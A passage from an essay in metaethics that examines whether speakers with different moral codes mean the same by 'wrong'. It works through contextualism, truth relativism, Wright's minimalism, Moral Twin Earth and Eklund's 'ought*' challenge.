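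Even what a much wiser Ana would believe isn't the same as what she means. Sawin illustrates this with the word "water". It may be true that, in Bob's language, a substance is water if and only if Bob would decide that it is, given all the time and intelligence he wants. But Bob can't use this as his definition, because he would have to decide whether something is water by asking what he would decide. Dai makes a similar point about pi. We might find its trillionth digit by working out what an idealised reasoner would answer, but that isn't what "the trillionth digit of pi" means.

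It is easy to confuse believing something with its being true, because people say "The sign is red" and "I believe the sign is red" in the same situations. In the comments on Sawin's essay, Alice bets Bob $500 that a sign is red, and loses when it turns out to be blue. If she had bet that she *believed* it was red, the sign's colour wouldn't have settled the bet. As another commenter points out, she and Bob would have had to examine her brain. Likewise, we could establish that Ana believes eating meat is wrong without learning anything about whether it is wrong.

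Dai qualifies this by saying that some uses of "ought" may not mean anything, though others clearly do, such as advice on how to get what you want. So the analogy with mathematics shows that a claim about what someone ought to do needn't be about anyone's opinion, but it doesn't show that the claim is about anything else.

### Which contextualist views survive

The comparison is harder to use against contextualism, because words that plainly depend on context pass the same tests. "The church is on the left" doesn't mean "I believe the church is on the left". A driver can be mistaken about it, change her mind when she sees the spire, and contradict a passenger who is facing the same way. Yet what is on the left depends on which way the speaker faces. A word can therefore be about the world rather than the speaker's opinions and still differ in content from one speaker to another.

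The argument also moves from a claim about beliefs to a claim about codes. The moral counterpart of "what I believe is true" is "what I believe is wrong". The argument shows that "wrong" doesn't mean this, but contextualists don't usually think it does. They think "wrong" concerns what some standard forbids, and Ana can be mistaken about what her own standard forbids. She may think a dessert is permissible, change her mind on learning that it contains gelatine, and contradict another vegetarian who hasn't read the label.

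So the comparison refutes the view that "wrong" means "I believe it is wrong". It also refutes one argument for contextualism, that people with different codes must mean different things by "wrong" simply because they apply it to different acts. It doesn't refute the versions of contextualism on which a community or a conversation supplies the standard, as Kratzer's semantics allows, because Ana's opinion doesn't settle what such a standard requires. The comparison best fits aspirational contextualism, on which "wrong" concerns the correct moral standard, because what that standard forbids is as independent of Ana's opinion as the presence of bacteria in the well.

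Versions that use the speaker's own standard have more trouble, because Ana can wonder whether her code itself is mistaken, and Ben seems to contradict her even though his code is different. But the dispute about the well is a poor model for these cases, because Ana and Ben would accept the same laboratory report about the water but disagree about what would count as a test in morality.

### A rule for "true" but not for "right"

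"True" also has something that "right" lacks, which is a simple rule for when it applies:

"p" is true if and only if p.

For example, "The well is safe" is true if and only if the well is safe. Once we know what a sentence says, the rule settles what it takes for the sentence to be true, and nobody's beliefs come into it. The rule also keeps speakers together. Suppose Ana's word is "true₁" and Ben's is "true₂", and both follow the rule for sentences that they understand in the same way:

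1. "p" is true₁ if and only if p.
2. "p" is true₂ if and only if p.
3. So "p" is true₁ if and only if "p" is true₂.

In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) relies on this fact to deny that "true" is ambiguous. Any two words that obey the rule for the same subject must apply to the same statements, no matter how much the people who use them disagree.

"Right" and "wrong" have no similar rule. A sentence's content supplies the condition for its truth, but an act such as eating meat has no content that could supply a condition for its wrongness. To finish the sentence "Eating meat is wrong if and only if", we need a moral opinion or another moral word. Ana and Ben both accept some general principles, such as that nothing is both wrong and permissible, and that people should avoid what is wrong. But these principles don't ensure that two speakers' words apply to the same things, as the rule for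 "true" does. If "wrong₁" applies to whatever Ana's code forbids and "wrong₂" to whatever Ben's code forbids, each of them can accept all the general principles for their own word, and the words will still apply to different acts.

The rule for "true" applies to moral sentences, so "Eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong. But the rule doesn't determine what the sentence means. If Ana says it and her "wrong" refers to her own code, her sentence is true if and only if her code forbids eating meat. If "wrong" stands for the same property whoever is speaking, her sentence is true if and only if eating meat has that property. "True" means the same thing in both cases, so the fact that its meaning is constant doesn't show that the meaning of "wrong" is too.

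### True in a language, wrong in a code

A relativist might reply that logicians make truth relative as well. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed how to define "true-in-L" for a particular language L. Glanzberg (2018), in *The Concept of Truth*, explains Tarski's test for such a definition, known as Convention T. For every sentence of L, the definition must entail a statement that gives the sentence's truth condition by translating it, such as this one:

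"Schnee ist weiß" is true-in-German if and only if snow is white.

If L has finitely many sentences, we can define truth for L by joining all these statements together. For languages with infinitely many, Tarski stated what each name refers to and which things satisfy each predicate, then gave rules for working out the truth of longer sentences from their parts.

We can define "wrong-in-M" for a moral code M in much the same way. For very simple versions of Ana's and Ben's codes, the definitions might be:

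- An act is wrong-in-Ana's-code if and only if it kills an animal for food or breaks a promise.
- An act is wrong-in-Ben's-code if and only if it breaks a promise.

Each definition settles which acts its predicate applies to, and a relativist may think that there is nothing more to say about wrongness.

Davidson's (1996) complaint about Tarski in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth* applies here too. Tarski defined truth for one language at a time, and proved that, given plausible assumptions, nobody can define it for all languages at once. He therefore didn't say what his definitions have in common, or what makes each of them a definition of *truth*. Davidson begins with Socrates, who asked Euthyphro what holiness is and rejected a list of holy things because he wanted to know what made them holy. The definitions for Ana's and Ben's codes are lists in this sense. We could write a similar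 one for illegal moves in chess, and we couldn't tell from the three lists alone that two of them concern morality.

Davidson himself thinks we recognise Tarski's definitions as definitions of truth because we already have a single concept of truth. He thinks this concept is too basic to define, but that we can explain it by relating it to belief, desire, cause and action. He counts the good and the right among our most basic concepts too. If he is right, the two moral lists may be united by the way wrongness is connected with decisions, blame and guilt, rather than by a more general definition. Ana and Ben could then share a concept even though their lists differ. But a contextualist can accept all those connections and still deny that they pick out one property.

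The comparison with Tarski also fails in another way. Logicians make truth relative to a language because the same string of letters can mean different things in different languages, as "Gift" means poison in German. Translation removes this relativity, since "Schnee ist weiß" and "Snow is white" must both be true or both be false. But translation can't reconcile the two codes, because Ana and Ben are judging the same act.

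In this respect a code seems more like a theory than a language. A claim can be true according to Ptolemy's astronomy, but that isn't a kind of truth, and a realist will add that being wrong according to Ben's code isn't a kind of wrongness. Harman would reply that a code is more like a frame of reference for motion. Both sides can find a comparison that suits them, so we need some other reason to decide whether wrongness is relative.

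### What it takes for a moral claim to be true

People often insist that a moral claim is *true* and not just their opinion. According to deflationists about truth, this doesn't commit them to realism, or even to the univocal view. W. V. Quine held that to call "Snow is white" true is in effect just to say that snow is white. "True" is still useful, because it lets us endorse claims without repeating them, as in "Most of what Ana said is true." But if Ana says "It is true that eating meat is wrong", she commits herself to nothing beyond "Eating meat is wrong". Realists, contextualists and expressivists can all say both sentences, so Ana's insistence on "true" doesn't help us choose between their accounts.

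Many deflationists appeal to Tarski, but Davidson objects that Tarski left the common concept of truth unexplained. Wright objects that truth and justification are different standards. For example, a jury may have excellent evidence against an innocent man, so that a guilty verdict is justified but not true. Wright infers that truth is a real property of claims, and that "true" is more than a device for endorsing them.

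He doesn't think it takes much for moral claims to have this property, however. On his view, known as minimalism, a kind of talk is capable of truth if its sentences behave grammatically like assertions and speakers recognise standards for accepting or rejecting them. We can negate moral sentences and put them after "if" and "believes that", and people do hold one another to standards in moral argument, so moral talk qualifies. A word then expresses truth if it satisfies certain platitudes. It has to obey the rule above, and it also has to fit principles such as these:

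- To assert something is to present it as true.
- A claim can be justified without being true.
- Truth doesn't come in degrees.
- If a claim is ever true, it always is.

Different things may still make claims true in different subjects. Wright compares this to identity. "Identical" always means the same, but the identity of a material object over time is arguably a matter of continuity in space and time, while two lines have the same direction if they are parallel. This comparison gives no reason to think that "wrong" could have one meaning while different things make the same act wrong in Ana's community and in Ben's. What identity consists in depends on the things being compared, not on who compares them. Anyone who asks whether two lines have the same direction is asking whether they are parallel, and Ana and Ben are likewise asking about the same act.

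For some subjects, it makes little sense to suppose there are truths no human being could ever recognise. Wright's example is comedy, since a situation can hardly be funny if nobody could find it funny. He thinks truth in these subjects can amount to "superassertibility". A claim is superassertible if some body of information justifies it and it stays justified however much anyone adds to or improves that information. A true moral claim might then be one that could survive any amount of further moral reflection.

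Someone can therefore call moral claims true without being a realist. Wright thinks a realist must also hold that moral judgement represents facts, roughly as a camera represents a scene. If two photographs of one scene are incompatible, a camera was faulty or someone misused it. Likewise, the realist must say that Ana or Ben reasoned badly or is unfit to judge. Wright lists the moral status of animals among the disputes where this seems doubtful.

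Wright also expects robust facts to explain more than our beliefs about them. The ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond has frozen, but also why goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person slips, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. An act's wrongness seems to explain things only through someone's recognising it. He allows that this won't trouble realists who base morality on God's will or identify wrongness with some natural property.

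Wright leaves open whether moral standards are local to a culture or a period. If they are, Ana's claim might be superassertible by her community's standards and Ben's by the standards of his. But if they use "wrong" with the same content, their claims can't both simply be true, since eating meat would then be both wrong and not wrong. We could deny that either claim is true, much as he thinks we hesitate to call either side right in an intractable dispute about what is funny. We could become contextualists and say that Ana and Ben use "wrong" with different contents. Or we could keep the shared content and make its truth relative.

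### One content, assessed by two codes

Truth relativists make the truth of a shared content relative. Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane developed the approach, and Stojanovic notes that MacFarlane left it to others to work out for moral words such as "good". In Kaplan's framework, a content is true or false at a possible world, and perhaps at a time. Relativists add a moral code. If we ignore time, the content of "Eating meat is wrong" becomes a set of pairs, each made up of a world w and a code m:

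{⟨w, m⟩ : eating meat is wrong according to m in w}

The actual world paired with Ana's code belongs to this set, and the actual world paired with Ben's code doesn't.

Silk (2013), in *Truth Conditions and the Meanings of Ethical Terms*, argues that contents of this kind capture what a competent speaker knows. To understand "Grass is green", you have to know in which possible worlds it would be true, but not which world is the actual one. Similarly, to understand "Eating meat is wrong", you have to know under which codes it would be true, but not which code is correct. Ana and Ben can both meet this condition, whatever their own codes forbid.

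Silk can also distinguish between sentences that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. "Torturing babies for fun is wrong" is presumably true in every possible world, and so is the four colour theorem, according to which any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. If a content were just a set of worlds, these two sentences would have the same content, though they are about different things. Silk can give them different contents because some possible codes permit the torture, while the theorem holds whatever the code.

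None of this rules out a single correct code, as Silk stresses. It becomes relativism only with the further claim that the relevant code is the one that belongs to whoever is assessing the claim:

| Claim | As Ana assesses it | As Ben assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Eating meat is wrong." | True | False |
| Ben: "Eating meat is not wrong." | False | True |
| Either of them: "Cows feel pain." | True | True |

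Exactly one of the first two claims is true no matter who assesses them, so the relativist can say that Ana and Ben contradict each other. But each has spoken truly by their own code, and nobody can assess the claims without using some code. Brogaard, in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, calls such a disagreement faultless. In an ordinary disagreement, each person would keep the same verdict in the other's position, but Ana would give Ben's verdict if she had his code.

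Relativism is strongest where contextualism has trouble, in explaining why people take back what they said. Suppose Ben says at twenty that eating meat is not wrong, and by forty he has adopted Ana's code. According to relativism, he now judges his old claim by his new code and finds it false. He should then say, "What I said was false," which is what people do say. He treats his old claim the same way Ana treats hers about the well.

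Relativists can also explain why Ben reports Ana's belief in her own words. "Ana thinks that eating meat is wrong" is true if eating meat is wrong, by Ana's code, in every situation compatible with what she thinks. "Ana *knows* that eating meat is wrong" is harder for them to explain. Jason Stanley objected that people can know only what is true, and that relativists have no good answer to whose code it must be true by. Brogaard suggests that it must be true by both Ana's code and the code of the person reporting it. This would explain why Ben refuses to say that Ana knows it, though it complicates the theory.

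Mistakes in one's own code are a more serious problem, and the comparison with "true" counts against relativism here. Ana can correctly say that some of her beliefs are false. But if she assesses "My moral code is mistaken" by that same code, she will find it false. Brogaard points out that "My moral standards are right" is at least not trivially true for everyone, since people with other standards will assess it as false. This doesn't help Ana, who is worried that her code is mistaken now. The relativist can tell her only that she may come to reject it, but someone who worries that a belief is false isn't just worrying that she will give it up. A relativist could avoid this by having her assess claims by an improved version of her code, but would then have to say what counts as an improvement.

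### Brogaard's alternative

Brogaard accepts that relativism fits the way people talk, but thinks a less radical theory fits it equally well. On the usual view, a remark's truth depends on the context in which someone makes it. Relativism adds a second context, that of the person assessing the remark, so no moral remark is true or false outright. If the purpose of an assertion is to add a truth to what the speakers take for granted, this makes it hard to say what people are doing when they assert things.

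On her own view, which she calls perspectivalism, moral claims also have a single content whose truth depends on a code. But whether a particular remark is true depends on the speaker's code, not on the assessor's. The views differ over Ben's old remark as follows:

| View | What Ben claimed at twenty | Is that claim true by his code at forty? | Was the remark itself true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism, with the speaker's own standard | Eating meat does not violate the code he has at twenty. | Yes; his new code makes no difference. | Yes |
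| Perspectivalism | Eating meat is not wrong. | No | Yes |
| Truth relativism | Eating meat is not wrong. | No | No, as Ben assesses it at forty |

When Ben says at forty that what he said was false, he is talking about the content of his old remark. He is now the speaker, so his new code applies. Perspectivalism, like relativism, therefore predicts that he will take the claim back. The theories differ only on whether the original remark, which he made at twenty under a different code, was true. Ordinary talk gives us little evidence about that, so Brogaard thinks we should choose the theory that requires less revision.

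Questions are a problem for her view. Suppose Ana, whose moral code forbids eating meat, asks Ben whether eating meat is wrong, and he says no. On an influential theory, the context in which someone asks a question determines its one true and complete answer. If Ana's code is the relevant one, that answer is yes, so Ben has answered incorrectly even if he has applied his own code perfectly. Brogaard replies that Ana may be asking an open question or asking for Ben's moral opinion. People do sometimes ask for opinions, but Ana may instead want to know whether eating meat is wrong, just as she might want to know whether a well is safe.

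### Disputes about logic

The dispute about the well is easy to understand because Ana and Ben agree about how to settle it. People who accept different logics are more like Ana and Ben when they argue about meat. A classical logician accepts every sentence of the form "p or not p". An intuitionist accepts such a sentence only if there is a way to prove or refute p, and so won't assert it about a mathematical claim that nobody knows how to prove or refute. The two can agree about which proofs mathematicians have found and still disagree about whether to accept "p or not p" for that claim.

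It is controversial whether the intuitionist and the classical logician mean the same thing by "or" and "not". If they don't, the intuitionist may not have denied anything the classical logician asserts. Critics use this possibility against logical pluralists, who hold that more than one logic is correct. Their "meaning-variance objection" is that rival logics can all be correct only if the logical words change meaning from one to another, in which case the logics aren't really rivals.

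Antonsen (2022), in *Logical contextualism*, tries to block the objection by letting "valid" depend on context. The context could be that of the person who calls an argument valid or, as in truth relativism, that of the person who assesses the remark. Antonsen recommends the first option to local pluralists, who think that different subjects call for different logics, and the second to global pluralists, who think that several logics are correct whatever the subject. Ana and Ben apply different standards to a single subject, so the second option is the closer parallel. Some intuitionists also hold that a mathematical claim is true only if it is provable, so the two sides in the dispute over logic may not even mean the same thing by "true".

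## What could fix one reference for all speakers

Any two words that obey the rule for "true" apply to the same sentences, but no such rule guarantees that Ana's "wrong" and Ben's "wrong" apply to the same things. If both words still refer to one property, something else must make them do so. The best-known proposal is that the property itself does this by influencing how people use the word.

### From water to goodness

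In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes like H2O. The inhabitants call it "water", and they are as ready as we are to apply the word to any clear, drinkable liquid. Most philosophers agree with Putnam that the inhabitants' word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. So if a visitor from Earth points at a lake there and says "That isn't water", and a local says "Yes, it is", they haven't contradicted each other.

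The visitor and the local have much the same habits and descriptions in mind, so Putnam looked for the difference in their surroundings. On his account, our word refers to whatever has the same internal structure as the samples people first called "water", as long as the right chain of communication connects our use to those samples. People could therefore talk about H2O for centuries before they knew any chemistry.

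Richard Boyd applied this approach to morality in 1988. Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* quotes his rough statement of the theory, which holds that a term refers to a property if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then "causally regulates" the use of the term. Boyd suggested that the property for "good" is a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life, which tend to support one another. People who live with or without these things learn from the experience, correct some of their opinions about what is good, and pass the corrections on.

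The theory appeals to realists because Ana and Ben can refer to a single property without sharing a definition or an accurate idea of it. On Boyd's view, Newton's followers referred to mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Likewise, if one property regulates "wrong" in the community where Ana and Ben learned English, they both refer to it, even though Ana treats the killing of an animal as decisive and Ben treats it as irrelevant. One of them is then mistaken about meat. The theory also explains why Moore's questions stay open, since nobody can discover what regulates a word by thinking about its meaning alone.

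### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story to attack Boyd's theory. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and its inhabitants have words that sound like "right", "wrong" and "good".
2. These words have the same practical role as ours. The inhabitants use them to think about people's well-being, normally act on them, and give them great weight in deciding what to do.
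3. On Earth, a consequentialist property regulates "right", such as producing the most happiness. On Moral Twin Earth a deontological property does, such as following a principle that one could will everybody to follow.
4. If the causal theory is true, "right" therefore refers to different properties on the two planets.
5. Suppose an Earthling says it would be right to kill one innocent person to save several others, and a Twin Earthling says it wouldn't be right. They really disagree.
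6. They couldn't really disagree if their words referred to different properties.
7. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

Travellers who learn about XYZ stop arguing about whether it is water, but those who learn what regulates "right" on Moral Twin Earth would, it seems, go on arguing about whether to kill the innocent person. The story updates Hare's missionary example by having the two communities differ in what causes their use of the word, rather than in their criteria for applying it. Horgan and Timmons think the same method works against almost any naturalist form of realism, which holds that moral properties are natural properties. Whatever natural fact a theory uses to fix the reference of "right", we can imagine two communities that differ in that fact but give the word the same practical role.

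### What would happen if the planets kept reasoning?

The story leaves out what happens on the two planets later, and Väyrynen thinks this weakens it. On Boyd's theory, people's word "good" refers to goodness only if at least some of them are fairly reliable at finding out about goodness in ordinary circumstances. If people on both planets keep reasoning about morality without self-interest or other biases, their views may or may not converge.

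If they converge, the same property has very probably been regulating both words all along, and the causal theory agrees with Horgan and Timmons that the planets share a subject. Boyd treats past disputes about slavery and the divine right of kings in this way. If the views never converge, at most one planet is getting closer to the truth about goodness. Something must have gone wrong on the other planet, and Väyrynen considers what it could be:

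- "Good" doesn't have the same practical role there. But the shared role was our main reason for thinking that the planets had the same subject.
- The inhabitants started with so many false beliefs about goodness that further reasoning couldn't correct them.
- They use methods that don't reliably detect goodness, though the methods may reliably detect something else.

In none of these cases, he argues, is it still intuitively clear that the two words refer to the same property.

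Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, also thinks that the example loses its force once we fill in the details. Improved versions of ourselves who had fully considered the Twin Earthlings' theory and rejected it would have reason to deny that the Twin Earthlings share their meaning of "right". We should respect their view, because they are in a better position to judge than we are. Merli adds that perhaps few moral theories could survive so much scrutiny, in which case very different starting points might lead to the same theory.

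A drawback of this reply is that nobody can yet tell whether Ana and Ben refer to the same property. Swinburne's appeal to centuries of reflection had the same drawback. The reply also limits how wrong a community can be. If a people had terrible moral beliefs and no reliable way of improving them, we would have to say that they were talking about something else, not that they were mistaken about goodness.

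### Are our impressions evidence?

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants for the sake of argument that people have the impression of disagreement, but denies that this impression is evidence about what moral words mean. She first points out that describing the Twin Earthlings as using the word "right" would already settle the question, because "right" is an English word with an English meaning. She says we should instead describe them as having a word "R", which works in their lives much as "right" works in ours.

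Readers of the story must then judge whether they would be disagreeing with speakers of a language that nobody has ever spoken. Linguists rely on speakers' judgements about their own language, and don't ask English speakers whether they could disagree with speakers of an imaginary one. Dowell thinks a theory of meaning is contingent and empirical, like a theory in biology, and nobody tests a biological theory by asking people what sounds like a biological process. Putnam's case is different because in it we use our own word "water" to describe XYZ.

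Dowell's objection also undermines an argument for other theories. Hare and many later writers, including some realists, count it in favour of their theories that they explain the disagreement in cases like this. The objection matters less for Ana and Ben. They speak English, as we do, so we can judge that they disagree without having an opinion about an invented language.

Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* accepts Dowell's objection for the sake of argument, then avoids it by removing the second speaker. In his Alien Nurse case, you are an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. The nurse doesn't know which of two planets you come from. On the first, overall happiness regulates moral words, and on the second, treating people as ends in themselves does. She asks whether it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill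 five people. You say it would clearly be wrong. She then learns that you come from the first planet and infers that the crash has impaired your moral judgement.

This sort of information wouldn't convince most of us that it is right to push the man on the bridge. If the causal theory were true of moral words, it would settle the matter, as similar information would for "water". If you learned that your beliefs about chemistry came from brain damage and that XYZ regulated "water" in your community, you would accept that water is XYZ.

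In another case, Grim Arc, racial, sexual and class hierarchies turn out to be the strongest influences on the use of "right" over the whole of history, past and future, and the last few centuries of concern for equality turn out to be an aberration. The causal theory would then imply that racism is right. The case also threatens the theory Dowell prefers, which she takes from Ruth Millikan. On that theory, a word stands for whatever it varies with when it performs the function that has kept it in use. Moral words might have survived because they help to maintain oppressive hierarchies.

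Boyd's defenders could say that prejudice is a distorting influence, so it doesn't regulate "right" in the relevant way. But they would need a way to tell distortion from genuine regulation without relying on their existing moral beliefs. Sinhababu's cases are better evidence than the original story because they require only a moral judgement in our own words. But they don't help the univocal view much. The astronaut may be willing to suppose that people on her planet have long been mistaken and people on the other planet have been right, but we would still need to explain what makes her word refer to the property that the other planet's people have been tracking.

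### Disagreement without a shared property

Horgan and Timmons assume that speakers can't really disagree unless their words refer to the same property. *Milk, honey, and the good life on moral Twin Earth* (Copp, 2000) defends synthetic moral naturalism, the view that moral properties are natural properties but we can't discover this from the meanings of words. Copp and Merli both distinguish judging that an act is morally right from judging that it is the thing to do, all things considered. The Earthling and the Twin Earthling may ascribe different properties when they argue about killing an innocent person, but one is for it and the other is against it.

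Merli proposes combining realism about "morally right" with expressivism about what Gibbard calls the "last ought before action", the "ought" we reach after weighing moral, prudential and financial considerations together. On this proposal, "morally right" refers to a natural property, while the last ought expresses a decision. Merli notes that someone who says a trip would be financially crazy may be urging us to stay at home or encouraging us to go anyway. Similarly, people can agree about what morality requires and still disagree about what to do.

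This preserves a disagreement between the travellers, but perhaps the wrong one, since they seemed to disagree about morality. Sinhababu makes the same complaint about Alien Nurse. The astronaut would have to think that pushing the man is morally right but that she doesn't care very much about morality, which gives up her moral belief too quickly. Copp also admits that naturalism has difficulty explaining the normativity of moral claims, though he thinks Moral Twin Earth doesn't threaten naturalism. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, reply that his attempts to escape their argument only make its force more obvious.

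Analytic naturalists have a different theory of reference, but can also give up the assumption that disagreement requires a shared property. According to Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, moral words get their meaning from "folk morality", the body of principles that best explains how ordinary people think and act in moral matters. It might connect wrongness with blame, promises and harm. To find out what "wrong" refers to, we write the whole theory as one long sentence and replace its moral words with variables:

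T(wrong, right, blameworthy, …) becomes T(x, y, z, …)

We then look for the properties that come closest to making the second sentence true. If they come close enough, "wrong" refers to the property that takes the place of x. Elliott and Isserow call this property the "best deserver" of the name. Folk morality needn't be correct in every detail for "wrong" to refer to something, just as ordinary people can confuse weight with mass and still be talking about something.

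If "the folk" are all human beings, as Elliott and Isserow assume, Ana and Ben share one folk morality and therefore mean the same by "wrong". They can still disagree about meat because each can reject parts of that morality. But if folk morality contains nothing decisive about animals, there may be two equally good candidates for what "wrong" refers to, one property that covers killing animals and one that doesn't. Ana and Ben would then share a meaning that doesn't settle which of them is right.

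On Moral Twin Earth the folk have a different theory, so their words may refer to different properties. Elliott and Isserow accept this and still find a disagreement. In their example, Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory, and Kano, who comes from another world, says it isn't. Both remarks could be true if the words differ in meaning, but Sonya also thinks people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity. Kano denies this, and neither of them needs the other's moral concepts to disagree about it.

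Horgan and Timmons also object that analytic naturalism would leave the two peoples unable to understand each other. Elliott and Isserow answer that understanding a moral theory means knowing how its properties relate to one another and to everything else. Anyone who knows this about her own theory can understand another by rearranging the relations. She may even have a concept her language has no word for, as English speakers presumably understood *Schadenfreude* before they borrowed the word from German.

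But "reason" and "ought" might also refer to different things on the two planets. Elliott and Isserow reply that speakers on both planets must still connect these words with the non-normative world in similar ways, for instance with motives and behaviour. Since the speakers also apply the words to different acts, their theories are likely to conflict about some non-normative matter. This reply is much less convincing for Ana and Ben. They agree about what cows feel and about every other relevant fact, so it is hard to find a non-normative claim that Ana accepts and Ben rejects.

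### Practical role and reference magnets

Other realists give up the causal theory and look for something else that would give moral words the same reference on both planets. Ralph Wedgwood thinks practical role can do this. Like Brandom, he explains a word's meaning by its part in reasoning, an approach known as conceptual role semantics. The standard example is "and". From "It is cold" and "It is wet" we can infer "It is cold and wet", and from that sentence we can infer each of the others. These rules determine what "and" means and when a sentence containing it is true. Wedgwood extends this approach to reasoning about what to do. Roughly, someone who accepts that one option is better than another is committed to preferring it, and "better" refers to whatever relation makes such preferences correct. Since the Twin Earthlings' moral words guide their decisions as ours do, their words refer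 to the same things as ours.

Robert Williams reaches a similar result from a different theory, which Dogramaci examines in detail. It holds that the correct interpretation of people is the one that makes them as rational as possible. For illustration, Williams supposes that "wrong" is the word whose application leads directly to blame, and that Kant's theory of right and wrong is true. Sally blames people for whatever she calls wrong, but after much thought and discussion she has become a utilitarian, so she misapplies the word. Her word still refers to wrongness as Kant described it, because that interpretation makes it rational for her to move from calling an act wrong to blaming someone for it.

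Suzy also goes directly from "wrong" to blame, but she doesn't use a theory to decide what is wrong. She takes the fact that an act fails to maximise happiness as a direct reason to call it wrong. If her word refers to Kantian wrongness, she is rational to blame people for acts she calls wrong, but irrational to call those acts wrong. Williams concludes that her word's reference is indeterminate. He considers her a strange case, but Dogramaci thinks that most of us are more like Suzy than like Sally. Someone who looks at a pork chop and thinks it is fine to eat hasn't consulted a moral theory. If Ana and Ben go from the facts about an animal to their verdicts just as directly, their shared practical role may not give them a shared reference.

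Many philosophers also find it hard to see how a role in guiding action could pick out one property rather than another. Williams's example works because he assumes that Kant's theory is true, so there is already a fact about which acts it makes sense to blame people for. Without such a fact, Ana's property and Ben's could fit the role equally well.

Mark van Roojen appeals instead to reference magnetism, an idea associated with David Lewis, as do Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson. Suppose people have applied "gold" to a thousand lumps, a few of which were pyrite. Their use fits "gold, or pyrite that someone has mistaken for gold" better than it fits gold. But the word still refers to gold, because gold is a more natural category, one that marks a real similarity between things. Words tend to refer to natural properties even when their use fits those properties imperfectly. If one moral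 property is much more natural than its rivals, the words on both planets may refer to it. This also avoids the trouble with Sinhababu's cases, because how natural a property is doesn't depend on which planet the speaker comes from.

However, Clarke-Doane (2026) points out in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that naturalness may be irrelevant to what we should do. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities apply "tasty" to different foods. One community's favourite foods all happen to contain a certain chemical element, so its word picks out a more natural property. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. Similarly, if Ana's property were more natural than Ben's, that might show what "wrong" refers to, but it wouldn't give Ben much reason to stop eating meat.

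A realist could answer that the relevant categories are moral ones. *'Good' On Twin Earth* (Sayre-McCord 1997) argues that moral words refer to kinds of things that are significant for moral theory, not for science. We don't defer to any scientist about what is good, as we defer to chemists about what water is. Two communities may therefore refer to the same moral kind even if the acts that influence their use of "right" have little in common scientifically. This account of reference is relevant to action. However, the killing of animals is significant in Ana's moral theory and not in Ben's, so we would have to know which moral theory is correct before we could say which kind their words refer to.

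### Realists who let the reference vary

Some realists simply accept that different communities refer to different things. Dogramaci, who had doubted that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs shared our moral concepts, develops this into a view he calls conceptual diversity. On Harman's relativism, a moral claim has a hidden place for a code. Dogramaci takes the code out of the claim and uses it only to explain which property the speaker's word stands for. If Ana and Ben came from separate communities, the two views would treat Ana's sentence differently:

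Harman: wrong(eating meat, Ana's code)

Dogramaci: wrong₁(eating meat)

Whether "Snow is white" is true depends on what the words mean in English, but the sentence is about snow, not English. In the same way, on Dogramaci's view, Ana's sentence is about eating meat, not her code. He thinks this is a great advantage. Harman and Sharon Street have to say that a sufficiently coherent tyrant has no reason to stop torturing people, because on their views claims about his reasons are partly about his own attitudes. Dogramaci can say that the tyrant has a reason to stop, whatever his attitudes are.

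Dogramaci assigns concepts to communities rather than individuals, because members of a community defer to one another about meaning. A stubborn meat-eater among vegans doesn't have a concept of his own that makes him right. Ana and Ben can contradict each other if they belong to the same community, but perhaps not if they come from different planets.

Williamson, who holds that every predicate corresponds to a property, is similarly relaxed about such cases in *Good as Usual* (2025). Street argued against Boyd that another community's "good" could stand for a different property, and that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would determine whose sense was better. Clarke-Doane reports that Williamson asks why this should prevent both communities from stating truths that don't depend on anybody's mind. Speakers' attitudes may help determine which property a word picks out, but that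 is true of every word.

Clarke-Doane agrees, and concludes that little is required for realism of this kind to be true. But it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Suppose our word "ought" applies to killing one person to save five, while another community's corresponding word applies to letting the five die. Both communities could know everything about the properties these words refer to and still face the question of whether to kill the one. Even a semanticist who knew everything about language couldn't answer that question by telling them what their words refer to.

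### "Ought" and "ought*"

Eklund turned this difficulty into a general challenge in his 2017 book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, and returned to it in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026). Suppose another community has a word "ought\*" that plays the same role in guiding action as our "ought" but refers to a different property. If we ought to spare the hen but ought\* to kill it, which should we do?

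Whichever normative word we use to compare "ought" with the other community's "ought\*", there may be a corresponding word that favours the other side. We ought to do what we ought to do, but it is equally true that we ought\* to do what we ought\* to do. If we say that there are good reasons to follow "ought", the other community will say that there are good reasons\* to follow "ought\*". McPherson calls this an "alarming symmetry".

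The symmetry is harmless if realism means only that some moral claims are objectively true, since claims about what we ought\* to do can be objectively true as well. Eklund calls this position "mere realism". But many realists also think that reality itself somehow favours some acts over others. Eklund calls them "ardent realists", and the symmetry is a problem for them because reality seems to favour neither "ought" nor "ought\*".

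Ardent realists can try to explain how one of the two concepts is privileged, which Eklund calls the direct strategy. If they say that the privileged concepts are the ones we ought to use, then "ought\*" is likewise privileged\*, because it is what we ought\* to use. If they say instead that privilege is some descriptive feature, such as naturalness, we can reasonably ask why that feature should guide our choice, as in the example of "tasty". Eklund is pessimistic about this strategy because it seems impossible even to state what the privilege would be.

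The metasemantic strategy is to deny that there could be a word like "ought\*", with the same practical role as "ought" but a different reference. Wedgwood's view that practical role fixes reference would rule out such a word. Eklund thinks a similar problem remains even if this view is correct. Another community might have normative words whose roles don't match ours one for one and which guide its members to quite different acts. We could still wonder which system of concepts to use, but we would have to ask this using a word from one of the systems.

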